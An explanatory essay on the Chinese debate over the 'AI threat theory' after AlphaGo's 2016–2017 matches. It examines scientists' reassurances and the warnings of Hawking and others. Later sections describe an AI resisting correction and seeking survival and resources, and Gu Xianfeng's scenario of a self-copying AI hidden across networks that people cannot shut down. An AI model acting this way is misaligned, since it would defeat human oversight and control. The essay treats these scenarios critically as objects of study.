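# The Chinese public debate on the "AI threat theory" after AlphaGo, 2016–2017

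## What was the "AI threat theory", and how did it reach the Chinese public?

"AI threat theory" (人工智能威胁论, or AI威胁论 for short) is a Chinese name for the claim that artificial intelligence endangers people's jobs, their control over machines, or the survival of humanity. The claim was already circulating in 2015, but it drew far more attention in March 2016, when the computer program AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go (围棋, *weiqi*), a board game of Chinese origin. AlphaGo was the work of DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Around the time of these two matches, newspapers, science magazines and online platforms in China carried a long argument over whether such machines were dangerous, and to whom.

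### What the label covered

The most down-to-earth fear under this name was the familiar prediction that AI will replace human workers. "Threat theory" has this meaning in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017) ("Two opposed views on whether AI will threaten humanity"), a survey of the debate that the magazine Keji Daobao (科技导报, "Science and Technology Review") printed in July 2017. Two years earlier, in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"), Liu Liyuan (2015) had sorted other worries into three layers for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui. The first was that people might misuse the technology, or its defects might do damage. The second was that people might leave every decision to computers and so lose their agency, and with it the meaning of their lives. The third was that an AI might turn bad and, driven by a consciousness of its own, attack people as in the *Terminator* films.

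*人机对战再掀人工智能热议* ("Human–machine match revives the debate on AI"; Zhu Yehua, 2016) summarised a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that fits none of these layers well. Hawking feared that a very capable system, without any malice, would efficiently reach goals that differ from people's, and he thought that this could end in human extinction. Researchers use the term "control problem" for the task of keeping such a system to what people want. A proof that machines have no consciousness would rebut the Terminator scenario without weakening Hawking's argument.

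Participants in the debate usually distinguished weak AI, which does one kind of task such as playing Go, from strong AI, which would match human intelligence in general. Some Chinese writers also required strong AI to be conscious. The next stage was superintelligence, and the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan told Liu that forecasts for getting there from strong AI ranged from two years to thirty.

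The other common term was the singularity (奇点). The American science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, and that the human era would then end. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and dated the singularity to 2045. He reasoned from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that a more advanced society also advances faster, so the 21st century should bring a thousand times the progress of the 20th. Chinese writers used the word in two senses, which Gu Xianfeng (2016) distinguished in *奇点降临* ("The singularity arrives"). The broad sense is the moment when machines overtake human intelligence in every area. Gu, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York, thought the true singularity was the moment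 when a computer can design a better computer than itself, or a program can produce a stronger program, after which people no longer play the leading part in development. The two moments need not coincide, because a program could become good at improving programs long before it could do everything that a person does.

The term "AI threat theory" tended to suggest doubt about the claim, but a writer's use of it is poor evidence of what the writer believed. The ending 论 (*lun*), meaning "theory" or "doctrine", is neutral and also appears in the Chinese words for relativity (相对论) and evolution (进化论). But 威胁论, "threat theory", was already part of 中国威胁论, "China threat theory", which Chinese writers had commonly used since the mid-1990s for foreign fears of China that they regarded as baseless or racist. Someone who met the new term in 2016 could easily take it for the name of another exaggerated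 fear. Opponents used it that way. Zhu Yehua reported, for example, that Andrew Ng of Stanford University dismissed the AI threat theory as commercial hype. But Zhu also described a strong camp of supporters, including He Wanqing, a council member of the China Computer Federation. He Wanqing said in an interview that he agreed with the theory, although he saw the danger in what people themselves do and fail to do, not in machines that surpass them in everything.

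### The debate before AlphaGo

Chinese readers had seen both the warnings and the reassurances a year before the Seoul match. In March 2015, *放一百个心,机器人不会反攻人类* ("Rest assured, robots will not turn on humanity") (Sherman, 2015) appeared on Fortune China's website. It contrasted the views of calmer academics with those of Hawking and Bill Gates. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought it unlikely that people would lose control of intelligent systems. Michael Littman of Brown University acknowledged more immediate worries, such as trading programs that crash an economy or an oversensitive grid controller that cuts off power to large numbers of people.

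Liu's report followed in April, and his interviewees already made many of the arguments that others would repeat after AlphaGo. Li Jie of the University of Cincinnati argued that an AI learns only inside its program, since software does not think and people have to write it. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science with a background in computing, described the brain as a complex, open system that computers were still very far from simulating. Liu added that scientists could not yet explain the nervous system of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, while a human brain has 100 billion. But Chen also warned that an AI that absorbed the whole messy body of human knowledge might form values from it, and that nobody could control which ones. Liu noted that not knowing how brains produce consciousness makes it hard to build a conscious machine on purpose, and also hard to rule out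 that one might arise by accident.

In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban brought superintelligence to a wider public with a two-part essay on his site, Wait But Why (2015). The first part described the narrow AI already in everyday use and the difficulty of getting from there to general intelligence. The second opened with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that humanity's whole future may depend on solving a very hard problem in an unknown amount of time. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) counted the posts among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. He agreed with them in general but corrected many details.

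According to *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") by William Wang (王威廉, 2015), a Chinese translation appeared in February and spread on the messaging app WeChat. Its title, "AI Reaches the Singularity: The Strongest Argument, a Trilogy", was bolder than the original's. Wang, then a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University, did not say how many people read the translation, but he thought the alarm among ordinary people was serious enough to answer in the magazine of the China Computer Federation that June. In his subtitle, he asked whether the singularity was a scientific theory or junk science.

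Wang began with the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory as an explanation of some part of nature that draws together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. He argued that the singularity meets none of these criteria, since it has no rigorous mathematical statement or proof, no testable measure, and no repeatable experiment on data. He added that in the ten years since Kurzweil's book, it had produced no technique that AI researchers could use.

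These points weaken Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, which is very hard to check before then because it names no quantity to measure along the way. They do much less to weaken the warning that a machine more capable than people might be hard to control. That warning describes a possible hazard, and a lack of proof that the hazard will arrive doesn't rule it out. The warning also doesn't depend on Kurzweil. Wang treated Urban's essay as an offshoot of Kurzweil's book and never mentioned Bostrom, whose worry doesn't require a date.

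Wang's other substantive argument was based on the state of AI in 2015. Speech recognition often failed with children, old people and strong regional accents. Translation between Spanish and English had improved, but translation from Chinese or Arabic into English remained poor. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. Wang concluded that people had "absolutely no need to worry" and closed with a colleague's joke that the robots' batteries would be flat in twenty minutes. His description of that year's systems was well informed, and it was a fair answer to anyone who expected disaster within months. But a conclusion about later decades also needed a premise about how fast the field would move, and Wang offered none.

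Much of the rest concerned Kurzweil himself. Wang searched two databases of research papers and found nothing by Kurzweil that he considered serious. He disputed Kurzweil's claim to have invented speech recognition and speech synthesis, and noted that Kurzweil took 250 pills a day in order to live until the singularity and sold longevity products to his followers. He also repeated an American journalist's list of the ways Kurzweil promoted junk science, which began with exploiting fear. Such a motive is a good reason to check Kurzweil's figures, but it does not make them wrong, and it has no bearing on Hawking or Gates, who had no such products to sell.

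### How AlphaGo played, and why Go had seemed safe

Go had seemed out of reach for computers for two reasons. Its 19-by-19 board allows far too many possible games for a computer to search through them all. Also, a chess program can estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces, but this doesn't work in Go, where strong players rely on a trained feeling for the whole board. After the IBM computer Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people came to see Go as a game that only humans could master, according to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity's Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017). Many expected programs to need another ten to thirty years to catch up with professionals.

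That estimate comes from *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian 2016), a paper for a Chinese journal by a Facebook researcher who had built a rival program. He explained that AlphaGo had four parts. A policy network, trained on records of strong players' games, scored each of the board's 361 points as a possible next move; its first choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time. A cruder move-picker matched the expert's move only 24.2% of the time but ran about a thousand times faster, so the program could use it to play a position out to the end and see who won. A value network estimated the winner directly from the position. DeepMind trained it on one position from each of 30 million games that the program had played against itself (self-play), so that the network could not simply memorise results. A tree search combined these parts. It first explored the moves that the policy network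 scored highly, judged the resulting positions with the value network and the fast playouts, and gave more weight to its own results as they accumulated.

Tian wrote that Go AI would not exist without the games that players had accumulated over a thousand years, and he expected DeepMind's plan to train a program from nothing to be very hard. A year later, human game records already mattered less. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, told a forum that the version that played Ke Jie had trained entirely on the self-play games of earlier versions, according to *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (Okun, 2017).

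### The matches and their audience

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Nie Weiping, a senior figure in Chinese Go, and Ke Jie had predicted an easy win for Lee, who had said that he would count a single loss as failure. The professional player Jiang Zhujiu believed that machines would beat people sooner or later, but after the first game he told Zhu Shiqi (2016) of the news site ifeng that he had not expected a machine to win before the fifth game. According to the interview's headline, scientists called it normal for robots to surpass people.

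Estimates of the Chinese audience differ widely, though all are large for a board game. Just after the match, Google wrote that tens of millions of people had watched live streams in China. It also reported 200 million page views for the match's hashtag on the microblog Weibo, but page views count clicks, not people. The company later put the online audience at 60 million, according to *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (Mcdonald, 2017). The anthropologist de Seta (2020) gives more than 280 million viewers in *CHINA.AI*. China had some 730 million internet users at the end of 2016, so 60 million would be about one in twelve of them and 280 million nearly two in five. None of these sources explains how viewers were counted.

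Ke Jie, then 18, gave live commentary on the Seoul games. After Lee's first loss, Ke wrote on Weibo that AlphaGo might beat Lee but could not beat him, a boast that Xinmin Weekly (2026) recalled ten years later. At the turn of the year, an anonymous player, mostly using the name "Master", began beating leading professionals online. On 4 January 2017 the public learned that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. It had won all 60 of its games, three of them against Ke. Gu Li, who also lost to Master, asked on Weibo whether a person who finds that his understanding and choices were wrong should carry on in error or reject his old self and start again. The Fortune China article *人工智能横扫围棋界,未来可能替人类做决策* ("AI sweeps the Go world and may make decisions for people in future"; Morris, 2017) quoted Gu and moved straight on to Japanese insurance workers who had just lost their jobs to AI.

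Ke had thought that AlphaGo won by sheer calculation. After facing Master he credited it with a sense of the whole board and an ability to keep teaching itself, as Zhu Yehua (2017), in *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* ("AlphaGo returns for a new human–machine contest"), reported. The two met officially in Wuzhen, a town near Shanghai, at a summit from 23 to 27 May 2017. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and then the other two. A year earlier the program had played like a human, he said after the first game, and now it played like a god of Go. DeepMind retired it from competition at the close of the summit. Looking back at 26, Ke called his early dismissal of AI "very naive" in the South China Morning Post's *Can't beat the machine?*

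A Chinese technology reporter at the match told Caixin Global (2017) that Ke's attitudes to AlphaGo in many ways reflected young Chinese people's attitudes to AI. Defeat did not make everyone more afraid. Qian Jianlun, who taught Go to preschool children in Wuzhen, had sensed a coming crisis after the Seoul match, but he told MIT Technology Review (*China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*) that by the end of the summit he was thinking about how to use AI in his work.

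Most Chinese fans could not watch Ke lose. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that officials had given their organisations oral orders not to broadcast the event live. One could not mention Google at all, and another could name the company but not write about its products. A Shanghai streaming platform had already sent staff to Wuzhen but called them back after it received the ban on 19 May. A written instruction also leaked online, though nobody could identify its source. The version that the International Business Times quoted banned live video, text and photographs, as well as alerts from sites and apps about the course or result of the match. Fans followed the moves on virtual boards that several sites updated by hand.

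Accounts differ on how widely the ordinary news covered the match. Mcdonald, writing for the Associated Press after the first game, found no television coverage and only brief reports, none of which named Google. Two days later, Reuters reported in Fortune (2017) that local outlets and social media were covering the match widely. These accounts could both be true if there were many short reports but no live pictures.

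The authorities gave no reason for the ban. AFP's *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) reported online speculation that it was related to Google, which had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking. De Seta thinks it more likely that officials feared the blow to national pride if an American AI beat a Chinese champion. The ban did not end public discussion of AI's dangers. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*, in print by July, mentioned Google by name, Ke's 3–0 defeat and the question of whether AI threatened humanity.

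## How did Chinese computer scientists answer after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol?

Most of the computer scientists whom Chinese journalists questioned in March 2016 told readers not to worry, but they gave quite different reasons, some of which events tested within two years. One of the fullest statements came on 9 March, the day of Lee's first loss, when ifeng published Zhu Shiqi's interview with the researchers Zhou Zhihua and William Wang. Zhou was a professor at Nanjing University and a leading Chinese specialist in machine learning, and Wang had attacked the singularity theory the year before.

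### A tool whose limits are known

Zhou said that serious AI research had never aimed to replace or threaten people and could not do so anyway. He argued that because AI is a science, whatever it produces has theoretical upper and lower bounds, and researchers know what a given technique can achieve. He compared AI to flight, saying that people built aeroplanes after seeing birds but can be sure that no aeroplane, however advanced, will ever raise chicks with a real bird. Losing to a tool did not trouble him, since cars had long been faster than people and computers better at calculating.

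Researchers' intentions are weak evidence about whether AI will be dangerous. The engineers who built the first car engines, for example, did not intend to warm the climate. The claim about limits matters more, because experts who can predict how far a technique will go can also tell whether it will become dangerous. Zhou made a forecast in the same interview that can be used to check whether experts are able to predict this.

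### Zhou's forecast and the two children

Zhou had expected AlphaGo to lose 0–5 or 1–4. According to what Google had published, the program combined deep learning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and tree search. None of these was new, and he doubted that they could reach the level of the best professionals unless Google was hiding something.

The interviewer asked about a Google engineer's remark that Lee might play a thousand practice games a year, while AlphaGo could play a million a day. Zhou thought the remark misleading. In self-play, as he described it, two models give each other "pseudo-labelled" examples, whose labels are guesses rather than known correct answers. Theory shows that this works only while both models are fairly good and differ a lot from each other. As they improve they become alike, and progress stops. How strong they can become then depends on the supply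 of real labels, which in Go meant records of games by players of Lee's strength. Zhou compared the models to two children ranked amateur 1 dan, who might reach 2 dan by playing only each other but would not reach 4 or 5 dan even with ten million games a day.

AlphaGo won 4–1. Wang had thought this the most likely score, though he allowed for a sudden leap in the program's recent development. The result did not by itself refute Zhou's reasoning, because this version of AlphaGo had learned from human games. Zhou had also explained in advance how a machine might win without being truly strong. Google could study Lee's recent games while Lee could not study AlphaGo's, and fear of an unfamiliar technology might unsettle a player. Zhou himself had found a Go program called Shoutan hard to beat for a game or two, until he learned its weaknesses and could give it a nine-stone head start. He proposed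 that Google test AlphaGo by putting it online and letting professionals play it for a while. It would pass the test if they still thought it had reached the top level.

Ten months later, DeepMind had done something close to this. Master won 60 straight online games in only seven days, according to an account published by the British Council. The games were fast, and a week gave the professionals little time to look for weaknesses. Even so, by April 2017 the public seemed to be betting on the machine, Zhu Yehua reported.

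The comparison with the children was tested in October 2017, when Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced in *AlphaGo Zero* a version that had started from scratch. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the program knew the rules but saw no human games and began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

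AlphaGo Zero did not stall at the level of Zhou's children because its corrections came from outside the two players' opinions. In each position, a neural network gave a probability *p* for every move and an estimate *v* of who would win. A tree search then ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and the move probabilities that came out of it, *π*, were usually much better than the network's first impression. At the end of the game the rules determined the winner, *z*, recorded as +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network to make this quantity smaller:

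(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*

(A further term, omitted here, keeps the network from fitting its examples too closely.) The first part shrinks as the network's forecast approaches the real result, and the second as its initial move probabilities approach those found by the search. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Two identical players can keep improving in this way because the search finds better moves than either would choose without it, and the final score is a true label. The theory that Zhou cited may well hold under its own conditions, but he was wrong to think that Go met them.

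This weakens the claim that researchers know a technique's limits in advance. Zhou was an expert, he had the published design, and he listed the right three ingredients, yet AlphaGo Zero used the same three and far exceeded the limit he had set. Even its developers, Silver and colleagues, called the 36-hour result surprising. However, Zhou's error was about how well a program could do its one task. It does not undermine his aeroplane comparison, which was about what kinds of task a machine could do at all, because AlphaGo Zero still only played Go.

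Zhou repeated the comparison in Nanjing University's *Artificial Intelligence*, an English version of a November 2017 profile in the People's Daily, explaining that aeroplanes cannot give birth to little aeroplanes. By then he also stressed that most scientists worked on weak AI, not strong AI. In a 2018 article he reportedly argued that researchers should not pursue strong AI. This is a different kind of reassurance, because advising against strong AI suggests that it might be possible.

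### One program, one task

Wang argued for calm on the grounds that AI systems were narrow. He gave the example of Watson, the IBM system that had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM had designed it so closely around the quiz that adapting it to medicine proved very difficult. He said that AlphaGo could not be applied directly to other tasks either, and that general AI was impossible for the time being. He also quoted a saying from the field, 有多少人工，就有多少智能, meaning that a system has as much intelligence as the human labour put into it. The saying is a pun on 人工, which means both "artificial" and "human labour".

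Zhu Yehua quoted Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that the match meant little for AI because solving Go did not advance work on language, images, reasoning or decision-making. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, by contrast, expected AlphaGo to be used in medicine and finance soon.

Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University described three ascending levels of AI in *“弱人工智能+”时代来了* ("The age of 'weak AI plus' has arrived"), an interview with Zhu Yehua (2016). He said that deep networks and large amounts of data had enabled perceptual intelligence, such as recognising objects and speech, to rival people's. Researchers were still struggling towards cognitive intelligence and had not begun on creative intelligence, which would need something like human flashes of insight. Deng therefore said that strong AI was a long way off and that nobody needed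 to fear it. He attributed AlphaGo's victory to the data from tens of millions of games. Keji Daobao reprinted these remarks almost word for word in July 2017, after Ke Jie had also lost.

Deng and Wei both wanted to calm people, but they disagreed about what AI could already do. Deng counted natural language understanding among the successes at the lowest level of his scale, while Wei listed it as unsolved. Deng mentioned in 2016 that a computer had passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Wei said in 2017 that this was still very hard for programs. Deng also credited Watson with diagnosing some diseases as well as top doctors did, but Wang saw it struggling in the same field.

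The argument that AlphaGo was narrow also confuses a program with the method behind it. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general form of AlphaGo Zero. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) described the algorithm as needing only the rules of a two-player strategy game, and plenty of hardware, to train a network to play at close to perfection. It learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Each trained network still played only one game, so Wang's statement about AlphaGo was correct, but DeepMind had applied the method to new tasks within two months. The broad systems of the 2020s mostly came from a different approach, the training of language models on enormous amounts of text. By 2026 a single model of this kind could translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. Wang had said only that general AI was impossible for the time being, so how much this should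 have reassured readers depended on how long it would remain true.

### Size, creativity and memory

People from three technology companies tried to calm the public at the TechCrunch conference in Beijing in November 2016, in remarks that Emma Lee (2016) reported for the news site TechNode. Xu Bing, a co-founder of the face recognition company SenseTime, said that the human brain has more than 300 billion neurons and that no computer platform could hold that many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. His neuron count was three times the one Liu Liyuan had given in 2015. A parameter also resembles a connection between neurons more than a neuron, and the brain has many trillions of connections, so comparing parameters with connections would have set a higher threshold. Less than five years later, in 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a model with 1.75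 trillion parameters, well above the 300 billion that Xu had said no platform could hold.

Du Yujin, who directed research and development for Microsoft's assistant Cortana, said that AI would need human creativity to outdo people, and that machines did well only in fields that people had defined. Gu Xianfeng, a computer scientist at Stony Brook, had offered counter-examples in March. He wrote that deep networks could extract a painter's style from one picture and apply it to another, and that a Google network had formed a concept of "cat" without anyone teaching it. AlphaGo Zero later came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known. It is hard to deny that the program invented something, but the example is consistent with Du's second point because people had defined Go.

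Yang Ming of Horizon Robotics, a maker of AI chips, pointed to long-term memory as something AI had yet to master. He also gave the panel's only forecast with a time frame, saying that for the next five to ten years AI might beat people in certain fields but not across the board. This was clearly right for the first five years. In late 2026, at the end of ten, AI is ahead of most people in much mental work, and whether the forecast still holds depends on what "across the board" includes.

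Xu's explanation for the panic is hard to reconcile with Zhou's confidence about limits. He thought the panic had returned because the results of deep learning were "a bit uncontrollable for human perceptions", as when Go masters judged some of AlphaGo's moves bad and those moves then decided the game.

### Chickens, rabbits and the iceberg

In July 2017 Wei Hui gave a public lecture with unusually concrete examples of what machines could not do. Wen Hui Bao (2017), the Shanghai newspaper that had carried Liu's report, printed it under a headline about his "iceberg rule". A month earlier AI-MATHS, a program from Chengdu, had scored 105 out of 150 on a mathematics paper from the *gaokao*, the university entrance examination. Wei attributed the lost points to the number of word problems. He said computers solve equations easily but would fail on an old Chinese puzzle in its original wording.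 The puzzle asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage if they have 10 heads and 30 legs between them (the answer is five of each). It doesn't mention how many legs each animal has, because any child knows.

His next example was a box of eggs in unfamiliar packaging. A person thinks of several ways to get the eggs out and picks the safest, but would pull without hesitation if the box held bolts. He also imagined giving a computer columns of numbers that obey Pythagoras' theorem. A network would learn to predict new values but never arrive at the theorem. He added that image search could find photographs of Shanghai's Oriental Pearl Tower but would fail on a sketch.

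Most of this list is out of date in 2026. An ordinary chatbot solves the cage puzzle as Wei worded it and explains the steps. It can also recognise a well-known building in a sketch and name Pythagoras' theorem when given numbers that fit it. Wei's point about the theorem still holds for a network trained only to turn one column into another, since the network contains no statement of the rule. The egg example is the least outdated. A chatbot can list ways of opening the box and the risks of each, but robots that can reliably do such things by hand have developed more slowly. Language models have also passed versions of the Turing test in which judges chat with a person and a program for a few minutes.

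Wei argued that AlphaGo succeeded because Go met three conditions: a regular and finite board, explicit rules, and a large stock of game records in a standard format. Three months later, AlphaGo Zero showed that the third condition was unnecessary. The other two still explain why its method transferred so easily to chess and would not have worked for opening the egg box.

Wei's iceberg rule was that nine-tenths of intelligence lies under water, so people should not think they have simulated it by copying the visible tenth. He supported this with a history of missed forecasts. Turing had expected a program to pass his test by 2000, and researchers in the 1960s had promised robot secretaries, robot psychotherapists and programs that could beat chess masters. Only the chess programs arrived, thirty years late. That is a fair warning to optimists, but AlphaGo came well before most people expected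 it.

The rule also led Wei to recommend studying the brain, which runs on 25 watts, as the most promising path, for example by recording the neurons of rats as they find their way through a maze. But machines gained the abilities he found missing mainly in another way. Language models learned much of the unspoken knowledge about rabbits and their legs from text in which people had happened to mention it. A machine could therefore acquire much of people's unspoken knowledge before anyone understood how the brain holds it, so slow progress in brain science gave less protection than Wei and Deng supposed.

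### Could people simply pull the plug?

Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan, based his argument more on human control than on the weakness of machines. In *Artificial Intelligence Witnesses a Bright Prospect*, the Fudan Development Institute's English account of an interview from the week of the Seoul match, he said that ethical rules guide robot research and that people would remain in control throughout. He joked that the easiest way to stop a machine from doing wrong was to unplug it, and readers of the ifeng interview made the same joke. Unplugging a machine works if people know where it is, someone notices the trouble in time, and that person is willing to act.

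In his article, Gu challenged the first of these conditions. He began with computer viruses, which copy themselves wherever they can. He proposed that any system that protects itself and resists harm has a "self", so viruses have a primitive one. Whether to call this a self is a matter of definition, but his argument depends only on the copying, not on consciousness.

Gu then compared AlphaGo to Bitcoin, the digital currency whose records are spread over a worldwide network of computers. Gu wrote that no government or private group could eliminate Bitcoin. If AlphaGo spread in the same way, people could get rid of it only if all the world's governments and organisations worked together to shut down the network and wipe the disks. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Bitcoin survives through the many people who choose to run its software and can earn money by doing so, whereas a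 rogue AI would have to run on machines whose owners wanted it gone. It would also need suitable hardware. The version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's specialised chips, spread over many machines. This obstacle soon shrank, as AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four of the chips.

Gu concluded that a program with AlphaGo's intelligence and a virus's drive, hidden in a network and evolving without pause, "should" be technically possible. This was conjecture, and he gave no design. AlphaGo's intelligence extended only to Go, while the program he described would have needed skill with computers to hide and defend itself. This objection is much weaker in 2026 than it was in 2016, because AI agents now write and run software.

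Gu also overstated how far AlphaGo developed by itself. He called it a new species that kept evolving, and thought that deep learning had come close to his singularity, or passed it, because networks improve by learning. Training changed the numbers inside AlphaGo's networks, but people designed its successors. Silver and colleagues found that one of their design changes, a newer type of network, added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Another, merging the policy and value networks, added around 600 more. Gu's scenario also depended on people to build the monster, and he suggested evil scientists, a terrorist organisation, or a giant such as Google or Baidu.

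Zhu Yehua reported that He Wanqing, the council member who accepted the threat theory, traced the danger to people's own cooperation and inaction. The short remark doesn't specify how this would happen, but a power switch, for example, is of little use to a company that can no longer work without the machine, or that has given nobody the job of watching it. Evidence that strong AI is far away doesn't answer this worry, because a weak system that people trust too much would be enough. He's position required fewer technical assumptions than any other in the debate, but it was so general that hardly any event could have proved it wrong.

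Press quotations don't show how many experts took each side, but a later survey gives some idea. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) analysed 1,032 responses they collected in China between May and July 2021. About 68% of all respondents thought that strong AI would pose an existential risk. Among the 63 who held honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations, the figure was 72%, although only about 5% of that group expected AI to match humans by 2030. The questionnaire was open to anyone online and spread partly through WeChat, so the sample may not be representative, and without a similar survey from 2016 nobody can tell whether opinions had changed. The answers don't contradict Zhou's view that weak AI was harmless, but 79% of the honoured experts also thought that people should develop strong AI, which he reportedly wanted researchers to leave alone.

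## How were Hawking and Musk cited, and what did readers say?

Chinese scientists supplied most of the technical arguments, but the press often introduced the dispute through famous foreigners. Zhu Yehua's report in Keji Daobao after the Seoul match put Hawking on one side with Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. On the other side were Mark Zuckerberg, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, all from the American technology industry.

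### The two camps in Keji Daobao

Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, called Hawking's and Musk's fears groundless in an interview about a German award he had received. He said that people build machines to be better than themselves at certain things, but that such a machine can't necessarily learn other things or connect different kinds of information. Ng said that professionals who had worked on the technology for years were far from worried about it. LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory, had told a computer vision conference in June 2015 that some people were afraid because they did not understand how AI worked, and that others promoted the threat theory for fame or commercial gain.

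Only Zuckerberg gave a reason that concerned the machines themselves, and it was the same argument about narrow programs that William Wang made. Ng and LeCun talked mainly about who was afraid and why. The objectors' own motives can be questioned too, since Facebook was investing heavily in AI and Ng was also chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, though Zhu gave only his position at Stanford.

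People who built AI signed an open letter supporting research on AI safety in January 2015, though this account could easily leave readers thinking that Hawking and Musk were frightened and AI's builders were not. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, which had Hawking and Musk on its scientific advisory board. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists all three founders of DeepMind among the early signatories. The list accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also includes LeCun. He could consistently support safety research and still think the talk of doom foolish, but a report that divided people into two camps left out that position.

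Zhu also wrote that Hawking and others had published an open letter in 2015 that demanded closer supervision of AI and was aimed mainly at American military drones. No single letter fits this description. The signatories of the January letter asked for research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial, and mentioned neither supervision nor drones. Hawking, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a second letter, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) released in July. It eventually had 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, as The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015) shows. They named no country and explicitly excluded remotely piloted drones whose targets people choose.

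### The control problem

Zhu added to this composite letter a remark from a third source, Hawking's answers on Reddit in October 2015. Hawking had said that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", according to the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015). In Zhu's version, malicious robots would not threaten humanity, but clever and capable AI would make it die out. Hawking had not called malicious machines harmless. He had also made his warning conditional, saying that people would be in trouble if a superintelligent AI had goals that didn't match theirs. Zhu included this condition in the next sentence.

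Hawking explained this with an anthill. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but will still flood a valley that has an anthill in it. Hawking did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position.

He took the next step of the argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A system is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running and has more resources. A very intelligent AI would therefore probably try to survive and acquire resources, whatever its designers had asked it to do. This makes the control problem more than a matter of careful programming, because a system with slightly wrong goals would also have a reason to stop people from correcting them.

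The argument does not show that disaster is unavoidable. Hawking said that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, so perhaps someone could design one that accepts correction. He placed the danger in the distant future and warned against trusting anyone who claimed to know when human-level AI would come. But he thought the solution might take decades to find, so people should start looking for it now and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". To refute him, a critic had to show that the problem was easy or could safely wait, not just that strong AI was far away.

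### Hawking's speech in Beijing

Chinese audiences heard a longer statement from Hawking on 27 April 2017, when the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) opened in Beijing with his video speech. The founder and the chief executive of the organising company had travelled to Britain in early April to meet him, according to *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (2017) ("Professor Hawking's speech at GMIC Beijing 2017"). Hawking said in the speech that United Nations talks on banning nuclear weapons had begun the week before. The talks opened on 27 March, so he probably prepared the speech about three weeks before the audience saw it.

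The science platform Zhishifenzi (知识分子, 2017) published the English text with a Chinese translation. Hawking began by saying that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. He saw no real difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers can in theory equal and then exceed human intelligence. He said an AI could redesign itself ever faster, while people would be limited by slow biological evolution.

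Hawking then separated near-term risks from long-term ones. In an emergency, a self-driving car might have to choose between a small risk of a major accident and a large probability of a minor one. Governments would have to define autonomy precisely if they banned autonomous weapons, or decide who was to blame for malfunctions if they didn't. He also mentioned job losses and AI that interprets large amounts of surveillance data. The long-term concern was that superintelligent systems might not act as people wished, and that people might lose control of them. Hawking said that existing tools, such as reinforcement learning and simple utility functions (formulas that score how good an outcome is), were inadequate for controlling such systems, and that the problem needed more research.

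Hawking did not explain why these tools fall short. The usual reason is that a system trained on a score pursues whatever the score counts, even in ways its designers didn't foresee. Reinforcement learning has since become one of the main ways to teach language models to follow instructions, so it has proved more useful than his brief remark suggests. But as of 2026, AI developers still have no reliable way to control a system more capable than people.

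Hawking said that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with people's, which is close to the *Terminator* scenario that Chinese scientists found easy to dismiss. This weakened his best argument, the anthill analogy, which doesn't require AI to have such a will.

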